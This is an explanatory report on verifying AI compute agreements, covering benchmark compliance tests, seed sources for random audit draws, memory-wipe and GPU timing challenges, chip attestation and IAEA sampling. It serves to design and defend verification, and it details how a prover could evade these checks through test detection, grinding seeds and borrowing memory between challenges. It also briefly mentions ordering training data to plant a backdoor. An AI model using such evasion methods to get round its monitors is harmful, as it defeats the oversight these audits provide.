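MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI computing systems, has used several of these precautions for years. Companies measure their own systems and submit the results, which customers use when buying hardware, so the companies have an incentive to cheat. The first call for inference results drew 14 organisations, according to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019). Version 5.1 drew a record 27, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

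The MLPerf tests cannot be secret, because every company has to run the same ones. A program called LoadGen sends queries to the system in a sequence set by a random seed and measures how fast the system answers. Under the submission rules, companies receive the seed one week before the deadline, so they have a week rather than months to tune their systems to that sequence. A system could also save time by storing its answers and reusing them when a query is repeated.

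Compliance tests address both tricks. One repeats the same queries to see whether the system becomes faster, and another replaces the announced seed with different ones to see whether it becomes slower. Companies run these tests themselves, once for each submitted run, and upload the logs. According to MLPerf's documentation, LoadGen switches into test mode when it finds a certain configuration file, so a system that looked for the same file could recognise the test. An early version of MLPerf's *inference rules* forbids systems to detect the benchmark. Companies must also submit the code that implements the benchmarks, and every submitter has a representative on the committee that reviews the results. Software that detects tests would therefore have to get past competitors with a strong interest in finding it.

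The compliance tests and code review can't rule out that a company invented its logs or used different hardware from what it described. In 2020, MLPerf introduced third-party audits with an element of random selection, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *MLPerf Inference v0.7 Results* (2020). The auditor signs a non-disclosure agreement and normally gets remote access to the system. If direct access isn't possible, the company shares its screen and types the commands the auditor dictates. Under MLPerf's audit guidelines, this should take between four hours and several days. The auditor compares the hardware with the description in the submission and has the company use the same code.

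The company knows that an audit is under way, so it could give the system special attention that day. But under the submission schedule, audit results are due a week after companies submit their own. By then the company has already declared its system's speed, and the system has to reach that speed with the declared hardware and code while the auditor watches.

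## Where the random numbers come from

Once the prover has committed to its record, someone has to select the segments to check. This takes only one random number, the seed, which a published program turns into the full list of 300 segments. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes such a program, which shuffles the list of records using numbers calculated from the seed and then takes as many as the audit requires. Anyone who knows the seed can repeat the calculation and get the same selection.

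The security of the draw therefore depends on who supplies the seed and when. The table compares six sources for the seed by whether the prover can predict the draw before committing to its record, whether either side can bias it, and whether an outsider, such as another treaty member, can check it afterwards.

| Source of the seed | Can the prover predict the draw? | Can either side bias it? | Can an outsider check it? |
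|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier chooses privately | Only if it leaks | The verifier can choose whatever it likes | No |
| The verifier commits to a seed and reveals it later | Only if the seed leaks | The verifier can search for a convenient seed beforehand | Yes, except whether the seed was random |
| Both sides contribute a number | No | Only by refusing to finish | Yes, if both sign their messages |
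| A public randomness beacon | Only if its operators collude | The prover can, if it may register several records | Yes |
| The hash of a future block in a blockchain | No, unless it produces the block | Whoever produces the block can discard it | Yes |
| A hash of the prover's own record | Yes | The prover can retry until it likes the result | Yes, except how often the prover retried |

### The verifier's private draw

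In the simplest arrangement, the verifier generates the random numbers on its own computer and announces them after receiving the root of the prover's Merkle tree. In AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' system for auditing fine-tuning by a cloud provider, the customer does this and can use any selection strategy.

The prover sees only a list of numbers, so it can't tell whether the inspectors chose them at random or to search for its secrets. Suppose that 50 of its 10,000 segments come from a week when it tried a new training method, and that inspectors from a rival state know which week. A random draw of 300 segments would include 1.5 of the 50 on average. To study the method, the inspectors could include three of them in every audit. A random draw would include three or more almost one time in five, so a single audit would give the prover no grounds for complaint.

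Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information, especially through the theft of models, data and code. Even in a closed auditing environment like Cankaya's, a verifier can learn one bit about a record by making its own cluster fail. If the verifier can also choose the record, it can choose what that bit is about.

A private draw also lets a friendly or bribed auditor pick the segments that the prover wants it to see. Karamuk and colleagues point out this weakness in TRUCE, a scheme for auditing secret AI test sets. TRUCE's auditor samples the items with its own randomness, so third parties can't re-check the selection.

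Sometimes a verifier has good reason to check particular segments, such as unusually large training steps. An agreement can set a published rule for choosing these segments and limit the number of targeted checks. The prover can then confirm that the rule selects the segments the verifier asked for, and all other checks must come from the random draw.

### Binding the verifier to a seed

The auditor can also commit to its random seed in advance. In the proposal by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it publishes a commitment to the seed before training begins and reveals the seed after freezing the developer's chain of hashes. A published function then uses the seed to select which training steps to check, which layers within those steps and which numbers within those layers. The developer compares the seed with the commitment and recalculates the selection, so the auditor cannot change it after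 seeing what the developer did.

The auditor can still influence the list through its choice of seed. In this design the list depends only on the seed, so before committing, the auditor could try seeds until one produced a list it liked. If it draws 300 steps out of 10,000, any particular step appears in 3 per cent of lists, so finding a seed that selects that step takes about 33 attempts. Finding one that selects three particular steps takes about 37,000, which is still little work for a computer. The auditor gains less from this than from choosing afterwards, because it has to guess which steps will be worth seeing. The parties could prevent this by calculating the list from both the seed and the developer's final hash. The auditor would have to fix its seed before that hash existed, and the developer would have to fix its record without knowing the seed, so neither could search for a favourable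 combination.

The auditor also has to keep the seed secret throughout training, which may take months. If the developer's government stole it in the first week, the developer would know every check in advance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a variant that would limit the damage, although they designed it for developers that cannot store the records of a whole run. It divides the run into windows, each with its own seed. The auditor commits to each seed before the window starts and reveals it after the window closes, but before the developer deletes the data.

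### Flipping a coin at a distance

Cryptographers have long known how two parties that don't trust each other can both contribute to a random result. Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to flip a coin for the car. Alice picks a number and sends Bob a scrambled version from which he can't recover it. Bob guesses whether the number has a certain property, such as being even, and has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob scrambles it himself to confirm that she hasn't changed it.

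In Blum's scrambling method, Bob multiplies two secret 80-digit primes of a suitable type. Alice squares her number, divides the square by Bob's product and sends him the remainder. Numbers of two different kinds give the same remainder, and there are equally many of each, so Bob cannot work out which kind Alice chose, however much computing he does. To switch to the other kind after hearing his guess, Alice would have to factor the product, which Blum assumed to be infeasible.

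A verifier could use a hash to commit to a number before the prover picks one. Suppose a record's segments are numbered 0 to 9,999 and the two sides want to draw one. The verifier picks 3,120 and sends a commitment to it. The prover replies with 8,455. The verifier then reveals its number, and both sides add the two numbers and keep the last four digits of the sum, which gives segment 1,575. If at least one side chose its number at random, every segment was equally likely. To draw 300 segments, they can combine two much longer numbers into a seed in the same way.

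But the verifier knows the result as soon as it receives the prover's number. If it doesn't want to check segment 1,575, it might claim the connection failed and ask to start again. Blum foresaw this. In his protocol, Alice and Bob sign their messages, and a judge can force a party that dislikes the result to finish.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two parties can't solve this problem by changing how they exchange messages. He considered two computers that communicate for r rounds, and required an honest one to produce a coin flip even if the other stopped cooperating. If the two always agree when both are honest, at least one of them can shift the other's chance of heads by 1/(8r + 2) or more by quitting at the right moment. That minimum is 10 percentage points for one round, 1.2 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred, so adding rounds can reduce the bias but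 can't eliminate it.

An audit can avoid Cleve's limit because the honest side doesn't have to accept a result if the other side quits. In the windowed variant by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, failing to reveal a seed or open a selected record counts as non-compliance and doesn't lead to a new draw. Such a rule works only if each side can prove which of them stopped, for instance by posting signed messages where others can see them.

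### Beacons and block hashes

Cleve's result applies when at least half of the participants may be cheating, which in a group of two means just one. Groups with an honest majority can do much better, which is an argument for bringing in outsiders.

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes new random numbers at set times. The prover and verifier agree on which future number to use, the prover sends its root before that number appears, and the number then determines the draw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs such a beacon. Its users have to trust the agency not to look at the numbers early or tamper with them. A rival of the United States would be unlikely to accept that condition in a treaty.

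Drand is a beacon run jointly by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy, so it doesn't depend on a single operator. One of its networks publishes a number every three seconds. Each number comes from a joint digital signature that requires contributions from a minimum number of operators, so nobody can calculate the number early unless at least that many collude. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the operators can't produce several and publish the one they prefer. Anyone can check the signature afterwards.

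Karamuk and colleagues built a sampling system called NoCherry around drand. The owner of a private dataset registers hashes of all its records with several independent servers, and the number that drand publishes two rounds later determines which records the owner must reveal. Servers reject any registration that arrives less than a second before that number is due. The servers don't have to communicate, and of those whose receipts the auditor requires, only one has to be honest about the time. In a test on a local network with artificial delays of up to three seconds, 126 of 140 submissions reached all three servers in time. An auditor of a months-long training run could avoid late arrivals by using a number from the following day.

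The prover can still try to get several draws. It might register five versions of the same record that differ only in the order of the segments, and show the auditor only the one that gets the most favourable draw. If 1 per cent of a large record is false, this raises the prover's chance of escaping 300 checks from 4.9 to 22 per cent.

A prover that gets an unfavourable draw could abandon the registration, blame a server that supposedly failed to respond, and start again under a new name. To prevent this, the auditor in NoCherry fixes a name for the audit in advance, and an honest server accepts only one record under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what they hold. A registered audit that remains incomplete normally counts as failed, which can also hurt an honest prover if a server breaks down. Two states could prevent restarts more easily, because the prover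 would send its root straight to the verifier, which would notice a second root.

Some designs take the seed from a blockchain, a shared ledger that grows by one block of entries at a time. SciCheck uses the hash of the first block added after the prover commits. *OVIG* (2026), in which a committee re-runs parts of a training run, allows either a block hash or a beacon.

A block hash is easier to manipulate than drand's numbers. Whoever produces a block sees its hash first and can discard the block if the hash gives an unfavourable draw. If the prover produces 30 per cent of all blocks and discards every one that would expose it, its chance of escaping 300 checks rises from 4.9 to about 6.9 per cent. It loses the reward for each discarded block, but that loss may be small compared with the value of hiding a large training run.

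### When a draw may be public

In a public-coin proof, the verifier sends the prover only its random numbers, which it does not need to hide. In a private-coin proof, the verifier keeps some of its random choices secret until the prover has answered.

Re-running randomly drawn segments of a committed record is a public-coin procedure. Everyone can learn which segments were drawn when the audited party does, because it can no longer change them. Secret test requests use private coins, which are random choices hidden from the audited party, because the requests are useless once it can recognise them.

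Crynux's *Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes another private-coin check, for a network of separately owned computers that run AI tasks. Repeating every task on several computers would waste much of the network's capacity, so the network repeats only a random sample. A computer must not learn that its task is in the sample before it has answered, and the draw must be checkable so that no participant can manipulate it.

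A challenge can safely be public if the record already covers everything the draw could select and the committed data determine the correct answer. Publishing the challenge also lets the prover confirm that nobody aimed the checks at its secrets.

While the work is still going on, a public draw from the finished part is harmless only if it reveals nothing about later draws. This is true, for example, when the verifier decides whether to check each segment independently and with the same probability.

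### Draws computed from the prover's own record

In a public-coin proof, the verifier contributes only random numbers, so a hash function can replace it. The cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this method, now called the Fiat-Shamir heuristic. In an audit, the prover would hash the root of its record and use the result as the seed. It could then open the segments that the seed selects without waiting for a verifier or a beacon, and anyone could later check that it had opened the right ones.

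The prover can't choose the draw directly, because any change to the record changes the hash unpredictably. But it can grind, meaning it calculates the draw before sending anything and makes a trivial change whenever the draw includes a false segment. For example, it could replace one of the secret random numbers that it adds to its segments before hashing them, recalculate the hashes between that segment and the root, and check the new draw. With a record of 10,000 segments, an ordinary computer can do this many times a second.

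If the chance of escape is 4.9 per cent per attempt, the prover needs about 20 attempts on average. It has a 63 per cent chance of escaping within 20 attempts and a 95 per cent chance within 60. An audit that seems to detect cheating 95 per cent of the time would therefore detect almost no cheating by a prover that can keep trying.

More checks make grinding harder. With n checks of a large record of which 1 per cent is false, the prover needs 1/0.99^n attempts on average. For 1,000 checks, that is about 23,000 attempts, which is still easy. To push the number to 2^80, or about a million billion billion, the verifier must solve

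n = 80 × ln 2 / −ln 0.99 ≈ 5,500

This is 18 times as many checks as the original 300. The stricter target of 2^128 attempts, common in modern cryptography, would require about 8,800 checks. That many may be practical if each one tests a single multiplication, but hardly if each one re-runs a stretch of training.

When a verifier or beacon supplies a single draw that cannot be repeated, 300 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance of detection. The prover can't test the draw in private, and the verifier catches it if the draw includes a corrupt step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the Fiat–Shamir method inside their cryptographic proofs but use the auditor's seed to select training steps. They calculate that if 1 per cent of steps were corrupt, a check of 1,000 steps would have a 0.0043 per cent chance of missing them all. That risk is small with a single draw, but the same checks would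 offer almost no protection if the developer could grind.

The verifier therefore has to be strict about allowing a second draw. Granting one after an alleged technical fault would nearly double the chance of escaping detection in 300 checks, from 4.9 to 9.6 per cent.

Hashing the record to get the seed does no harm if the hash also includes a number that nobody knows when the provider commits to the record. In *OVIG*, the seed is a hash of the provider's commitments and a block hash or beacon value that appears after the provider has posted those commitments. The provider can't calculate this seed in advance, so it can't try different commitments until one gives a favorable seed.

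### Rolling dice in public

Election officials in parts of the United States already use public random draws to check vote counts. In a risk-limiting audit, people examine a random sample of paper ballots to test whether the machines reported the right winner. The audit limits the risk of confirming a wrong result to a chosen value, such as 5 per cent. Colorado, which introduced these audits statewide in 2017, uses dice. The steps come in this order:

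1. Each county finishes its machine count and submits a ballot manifest, a list of all batches of ballots with the number in each and where they are stored. Counties whose machines record every ballot individually also submit those records.
2. At a public meeting, participants roll a ten-sided die 20 times. The digits form the seed.
3. A published program turns the seed and the manifests into a list of ballots. Anyone with the same inputs can recalculate it.
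4. Teams in the counties take those ballots out of storage and write down the votes that they see.
5. Officials compare the votes with the machine results. If the evidence is strong enough, the audit ends. Otherwise they draw more ballots and, if necessary, count them all by hand.

A county official who had altered the machine records would have to submit them before knowing which ballots the teams would examine. The officials running the audit can't steer it away from a suspicious county either, because the dice determine the list. Drawing by beacon from a committed record has the same structure. Karamuk and colleagues describe one of NoCherry's two selection methods as this procedure with a beacon in place of the dice, and note that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest has named NIST's beacon as an alternative for elections.

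Using dice to choose ballots doesn't show that the ballot manifest is complete. Election auditors check this separately, and a verifier of AI computing likewise needs other evidence that the ledger contains all the work.

People who follow the meeting remotely have to trust those in the room, but two delegations negotiating over AI could both attend and bring their own dice. Some arms control procedures similarly let both sides help select inspection equipment. The delegations could roll at the same time, add each pair of digits and keep the last digit of each sum. As long as one side's dice were fair, the other side could not determine the seed by using loaded dice.

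## Fresh random values that the hardware must answer at once

A random draw from the prover's ledger can't select work that the prover left out of it. To find out what a chip currently holds in memory, which software it is running or roughly where it is, the verifier has to query the machine itself.

A useful challenge contains a nonce (a fresh random value), so that the prover can't replay an old answer. It also has a deadline, so that the prover doesn't have time to fetch the answer from another machine or compute it from scratch after the challenge arrives.

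### Filling the memory

Suppose an agreement requires certain chips to stay idle. Training a large model takes a lot of memory, so the verifier can hinder it by filling the chips' memory with random data and checking that the data stay there. Random data can't be compressed, so each gigabyte of it takes up a full gigabyte of memory.

In the simplest version, the verifier fills the prover's memory with random data and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. It can generate the data from a secret seed, so it does not need to store a copy. As with segments, if the prover has overwritten 1 per cent of the data to make room for hidden work, 300 requests give the verifier a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap. Reading a memory location takes very little work compared with re-running a training segment, so the verifier can make far more requests. With 10,000, it would almost certainly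 detect a prover that had overwritten even 0.1 per cent of the data.

The verifier could also ask for a checksum of the whole memory that depends on the nonce, so that one short answer covers every location. But reading the whole memory takes longer than reading one value, so the deadline must be longer, which gives the prover more time to fetch data from a disk or have another processor compute part of the checksum.

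A program can still compute when memory is full by using occupied memory as scratch space and restoring the contents afterwards. Theorists call this catalytic computing. It would probably help little in training a model, and a question sent at an unpredictable moment could expose the program by arriving before it had restored the contents.

In the MIRI system overview, Cankaya lists four ways to evade a memory challenge: keep the data elsewhere, recalculate them on demand, have another machine recalculate them, or disable the device that issues the challenges. The deadline has to prevent the first three, so the time each source of an answer takes matters. The first three rows below are Cankaya's figures, and the last is the deadline that the engineering firm Amodo Design assumed in a test of memory wiping.

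| Event | Approximate time in microseconds (millionths of a second) |
|---|---|
| A server reads a value from its own memory | 0.1 |
| A server fetches a value from another server's memory | 1 to 2 |
| A very fast disk returns a value | 3 to 6 |
| The deadline in Amodo's test expires | 1,000 |

### Telling one server from the next

A server that must fetch the answer from its neighbour takes at least a microsecond longer to reply than one that has it in its own memory. Cankaya estimates that, with network software tuned for the purpose, reply times vary by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so the extra delay should be about ten times as large as the normal variation.

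This is a calculation from published component speeds. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet used timed challenges to distinguish one server's memory from another's, at any point in a network. The measuring device would probably have to sit right next to the server, because each network switch in between can add variation to the timing. Cankaya expects one device for each group of tightly connected chips to cost far less than the chips. The device would still need a protocol that works with many kinds of data, nonces the prover can't predict, and protection against tampering. The overview treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps, which are easier to install.

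If the verifier cannot tell from response times which of two memories the prover is using, it has to fill both at once. Otherwise the prover can move its secret data to whichever one the verifier isn't filling.

### How long a wipe takes

Memory challenges can also confirm that a prover has wiped its machines. The prover overwrites everything on them, answers the verifier's challenges, and then reloads only what the agreement permits. Any progress from a hidden training run since the last wipe is lost, unless the prover copied it off the machines first.

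Wipes would therefore work best alongside a limit on outgoing traffic. Suppose each rack of servers may send at most 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text. Sending a trillion updated weights of one byte each would take about 28 hours. If every rack had to wipe its memory every 12 hours, the prover could send out less than half of the weights before a wipe.

Such a schedule is practical only if a machine can wipe itself fast enough. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes Amodo's first experiments. Amodo considered sending the random data over the network, but filling the roughly 500 terabytes in a rack would take two to three hours at a typical 400 gigabits a second. It decided instead to have each machine generate the data from a short seed.

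But a prover that knows the seed can delete the data and recalculate whatever the verifier asks for. Amodo's program makes that slow. It calculates each value by hashing several earlier values, which are themselves hashes of still earlier ones, and keeps only values that would take a long time to recalculate. Before the wipe begins, the verifier can calculate the few values it intends to ask about.

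Filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) in this way would take about 61 hours, because the processor would have to calculate roughly 2,000 values for each one it kept. Amodo cut the time by dividing the memory into chunks, each requiring a shorter chain of calculations.

Shorter chains are also quicker to recalculate, so the chunks can't be too small. With a deadline of one millisecond, the test machine's main processor had time for about 40,900 hashes. Amodo chose chunks in which replacing a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, or 1.6 milliseconds on the same processor. This margin is fairly narrow, because a prover could cheat and still answer in time if the verifier had to allow two milliseconds, or if the prover secretly connected a processor twice as fast. Longer chains would be safer, but they would make every wipe take longer.

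Amodo ran these tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips and scaled the results up to one compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system. It estimates that wiping the tray would take about 43 minutes, not counting disks. The post corrects an earlier version, which had left out part of the security requirement when calculating the wipe time.

Disks are far slower. The one Amodo tested had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes a second, but after the first 12 gibibytes it slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second, and filling its one terabyte took more than an hour and a half. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take over 24 hours, so a machine on the 12-hour schedule could not finish one wipe before the next was due. samdorey raises the possibility of writing to several disks in parallel, or of designing data centres in which the disks are separate from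 the computing trays. The second idea could make the 12-hour schedule feasible, since a wipe without the disks would take 43 minutes, or about 6 per cent of a machine's time.

Some memory always stays unwiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to wipe the rest. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, Amodo's program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory and all of an attached disk. Amodo thinks it can keep the unwiped part below one gibibyte on larger systems. That is far less than the weights of a frontier model take up, but it could hold a small language model or the instructions for resuming a hidden job.

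The assumed deadline of one millisecond is too short to recalculate a missing value, but it is at least 500 times as long as a server needs to fetch one from its neighbour. All connected machines would therefore have to wipe their memory at the same time, or the verifier would have to disconnect them from one another first. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo lists wiping it among its open questions. Amodo has not yet demonstrated a verified wipe of a whole rack, let alone of a cluster whose owner was trying to cheat.

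### Questioning a chip while it works

Idle or freshly wiped machines are easier to challenge than busy ones. But most agreements would let the prover keep using its chips, so the verifier would have to send its challenges while the chips are doing other work.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested several ways to do this without trusting either the chip's firmware or the computer it is plugged into. Three of them give the chip a continuous series of puzzles and measure how long it takes to solve them. One uses a brute-force search for a number with a certain hash, another uses a long calculation whose steps cannot run in parallel, and the third uses multiplication of very large matrices, which is most of what language models do. When a language model ran on the same chip, the puzzles took longer, and larger models generally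 caused longer delays. The delays can therefore reveal that a chip is doing something else. However, the puzzles use electricity, and they slow down legitimate work by competing with it for the same circuits.

The fourth method needs only occasional challenges. The verifier first loads a large block of random data into the chip's own fast memory. It then sends nonces at random moments, and the chip has to mix them with the stored data and return a hash. If the prover has moved the data to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for another model, the chip has to fetch the data over a slower connection.

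In 550 trials on an Nvidia H100 with a 60-gigabyte block, moving the data delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds. The slow and fast reply times did not overlap, and the researchers could still tell them apart when they sent the questions remotely. When they loaded Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large to fit alongside the block, some of the random data spilled into ordinary memory and the replies slowed down visibly. Between questions, the method used almost no extra power and had little effect on the speed of a legitimate model. However, a 60-gigabyte block takes up most of an H100's memory, so an honest user could run only a fairly small model in the rest.

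Monfared and colleagues call these measurements heuristic indicators and leave the choice of a threshold to later work, so the method has no false-alarm rate yet. In a large data centre, that rate would have to be extremely low. The researchers waited a minute on average between questions, and at that pace 10,000 chips would get 14.4 million questions a day. If one honest reply in a million came too late, the verifier would have about 14 false alarms to investigate every day. The verifier could choose to investigate only repeated delays from the same chip, but then a prover that needed the memory only briefly would be less likely to be caught.

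The prover can also exploit the timing of the questions by counting the seconds between them. After each question, the verifier waits for a random period between zero and 120 seconds, with every length equally likely. Monfared and colleagues prefer this because it prevents long gaps, and say they found no practical advantage in the alternatives. Just after a question, the chance of another within ten seconds is 8 per cent, but if 110 seconds have passed without one, the next is certain to come within ten. A prover that wants to borrow the memory for ten seconds should therefore do it right after answering. If a question were equally likely at every moment, with the same average wait, the chance of one in any ten-second period would be about 15 per cent, however long ago the last one came. Some gaps would be longer than 120 seconds, but the prover could not tell in advance which ones.

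The prover might also pass a question to a different chip. To make this harder, the researchers propose tying the answer to the tiny rounding errors typical of each chip model. This could expose an answer from an older or cheaper chip, but not one from a second H100. They accept this limitation. A prover has little to gain from using a second H100 anyway, since that chip's memory is then full of random data instead of the first chip's.

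### A program that checks itself

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) uses fresh random numbers and a deadline to check which code a chip is running. It was built for Nvidia's A100, which has no hardware support for proving what it runs. The verifier loads a small program onto the chip and sends it random numbers, one for each processing unit. Starting from those numbers, the program calculates a checksum of its own instructions. The verifier accepts the result only if it is correct and arrives on time.

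An attacker who has altered the program could try to calculate the checksum from a clean copy of the original. SAGE is designed to make this noticeably slower. The program reads its own instructions in an unpredictable order, so the attacker would have to intercept every read to hide the altered instructions. It also uses as many registers as it can, which are the chip's fastest storage. If the attacker's code needs a few more, some values move to slower memory, where each access takes about 30 clock cycles instead of four.

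If every check passes, the program and the verifier agree on a secret key, after which the chip accepts only commands with the right signature. The verifier then knows that its own code is running unaltered.

The check is secure only if the program is as fast as possible, because someone who found a quicker way to calculate the same checksum could use the time saved to hide a change. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that the verifier knows the exact model and clock speed of the chip and runs on the same machine, inside a protected area of an Intel processor. They trust the hardware and aim to stop remote attackers who have taken over the software. A data centre's owner could also replace the chip with a faster one or attack the Intel processor, whose protected area Monfared and colleagues describe as repeatedly broken. SAGE therefore suits a customer worried about hackers much better than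 a government worried about the owner.

### Signed reports from the chip

Newer AI chips can describe their own state in a procedure called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. On request, the chip produces a report of its identity, firmware and security settings, and signs it with that key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the report with a list of approved versions.

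A signature alone doesn't show when the chip made the report. An operator could save a good report in January, install altered firmware in February and send the old report in March, and its signature would still be valid. If the chip has to include the verifier's nonce (a fresh random value) in what it signs, the verifier can reject the January report because it doesn't contain the new nonce.

In an audit, the verifier also needs to send its own nonces and receive the signed reports directly. According to NVIDIA's documentation for its attestation kit, a chip in confidential computing mode does not automatically become ready for work when it passes attestation, so the user or the system that manages the chips has to make it ready. This makes sense for a cloud customer who wants to be sure of a machine before sending it private data, but in an audit the party that manages the chips is the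 one under suspicion.

Even a fresh report reveals little about what the chip is being used for, because a chip running approved firmware can train a forbidden model as easily as a permitted one. The report describes only a single moment, and the prover can switch software afterwards if the hardware allows it. A nonce also doesn't show which building the chip is in.

The check also depends on the secret key staying secret. If the prover extracts it, an ordinary computer can sign any answer the verifier expects, with any nonce. Monfared and colleagues point out that Nvidia's confidential computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already broken this protection at low cost. In slides about SAGE, Ivanov and colleagues call hardware attestation difficult to secure and impossible to patch. Rival states face a further problem that no improvement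 in the chip would remove. Cankaya doubts that either side would trust a commercial manufacturer to resist pressure from foreign governments or its own. A Chinese inspector, for example, would have to believe that the US government had never asked an American chip maker for its keys.

### Measuring distance with a stopwatch

A verifier can estimate where a chip is by timing its signed reply. Governments are interested in this mainly because of smuggling. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Senate by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, called for location verification on export-controlled AI chips but did not prescribe a technique.

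No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a verifier's server sends a nonce and gets the signed answer back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it is closer, because light in optical fibre is about a third slower and the chip needs time to sign.

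Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres from a verifier's server in Singapore. An answer from the data centre could arrive within a few milliseconds. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. So an answer within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, whatever the operator does to its network.

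A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the connection may be congested. The verifier can repeat the question with new nonces and use the fastest reply, since delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer. It should not subtract a typical signing time from the result. Subtracting two milliseconds would shorten the estimated distance by 300 kilometres, and an operator that had found a way to sign faster could exploit this.

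Without a nonce, the operator could have the chip sign the answer in advance and store it on a cheap computer in Singapore. With a key extracted from the chip, that computer could sign the answers itself, so a location check is no more secure than the key. Monfared and colleagues suggest that their timed puzzles might one day help detect false locations without such a key, but they did not test this.

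A smuggled chip can also stay offline. An agreement would have to specify how long a chip may go without answering before someone looks for it.

### Seeds for a training run

Fresh random values can make it harder to invent a training history, even without a deadline of a few milliseconds. A training run normally starts from random weights and processes its data in random order, and the software generates both from seeds. If the prover chooses the seeds and reveals them only later, it has some freedom to fit the history to a model it already has. It could train a model in secret, then claim that the resulting weights were the random start of a much shorter run.

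This kind of forgery would undermine Shavit's proposal for sampling chips, which depends on training transcripts. In the 2023 paper *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way for developers to commit to their random seed before training. Under a stricter arrangement, the verifier would issue the seed on the day training begins. The verifier could then generate the starting weights itself with a published program and compare them with the prover's first checkpoint.

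If a random seed issued on March 1 determines a model's initial weights, no record starting from those weights can be older than March 1. If the prover's commitment to the record arrives on March 2, the record must have existed by then. The prover therefore had only one day to produce that part of the history, honestly or not, whereas a forger might have had months without the seed.

Forgery is still possible. Fang and colleagues forged a gradual path from random weights to a stolen model, and such a path could just as well begin at the verifier's starting weights. The verifier therefore still has to re-run segments, with a tolerance tight enough to expose the forgery.

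The verifier should supply the seed for the data order only after the prover has committed to the data. A prover that controlled the order could hold back examples that plant a backdoor until the last few training steps, because models tend to retain the most recent examples most strongly. If the verifier's seed sets the order, those examples would be scattered across the run.

Training runs crash, and developers sometimes restart them with different settings or data. An agreement would have to specify when a restart gets a new seed, and the verifier would have to count the restarts. Otherwise, the prover could keep reporting crashes until it got a convenient seed.

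## Random and short-notice inspections in arms control

Most of the audits described so far exist only as proposals or prototypes, but nuclear inspectors have long used random samples and surprise visits, sometimes when the states involved regarded each other as enemies. Physicists have also tested ways to check a warhead without learning its design, though no treaty has adopted them.

### How the IAEA picks what to measure

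The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A plant's operator declares how much material each container or fuel assembly holds, and inspectors measure a random sample. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA gives a formula for the size of the sample, which in slightly different notation is

n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

N is the number of items in a group of similar items, and β is the inspectors' accepted risk of missing a diversion. The term r is the minimum number of items the operator would need to falsify to obtain the amount of material the inspectors are looking for. Inspectors calculate r by dividing that amount by the average amount in an item and rounding up.

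If inspectors measure n of N items, they miss any particular false item with probability 1 − n/N and miss all r false items with probability about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

If 100 of the data centre's 10,000 segments are false, the IAEA's formula for a 5 per cent risk of missing them all gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) = 295.1 checks, rounded up to 296. An exact calculation gives 294. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards, the exact method requires at most three fewer measurements than the IAEA's.

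The IAEA often accepts a much higher risk than 5 per cent. Its common targets for the detection probability are 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which would require 23, 70 and 228 checks in the example. According to the glossary, the real probability may be lower, because a measurement can fail to recognise a false item.

The number of containers inspectors must check depends on how the operator cheats. Suppose a store holds 500 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium each, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 8 kilograms are missing. If the operator empties four containers, inspectors must check 219, but a simple instrument can recognise an empty one. If the operator takes 200 grams from each of 40 containers, inspectors need to check only 28, but their instrument must be able to detect a 10 per cent shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides its sample among methods of different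 precision. An AI auditor could do the same, using a quick test to find segments the prover has made up entirely and a few exact re-runs to find subtle changes.

### Surprise visits and the declarations behind them

The IAEA normally announces a routine inspection at least 24 hours ahead if a plant handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 per cent, and a week ahead otherwise. It may carry out some routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

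The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections at plants that make nuclear fuel. Surprise alone would achieve little, because an operator that wrote its declaration after learning of an inspection could describe whatever was in the building. The operator therefore sends its operating data to a "mailbox" in near real time, so that inspectors can compare the plant with a declaration that already exists. The mailbox fixes the operator's claims in advance, as the root of a Merkle tree does in an AI audit.

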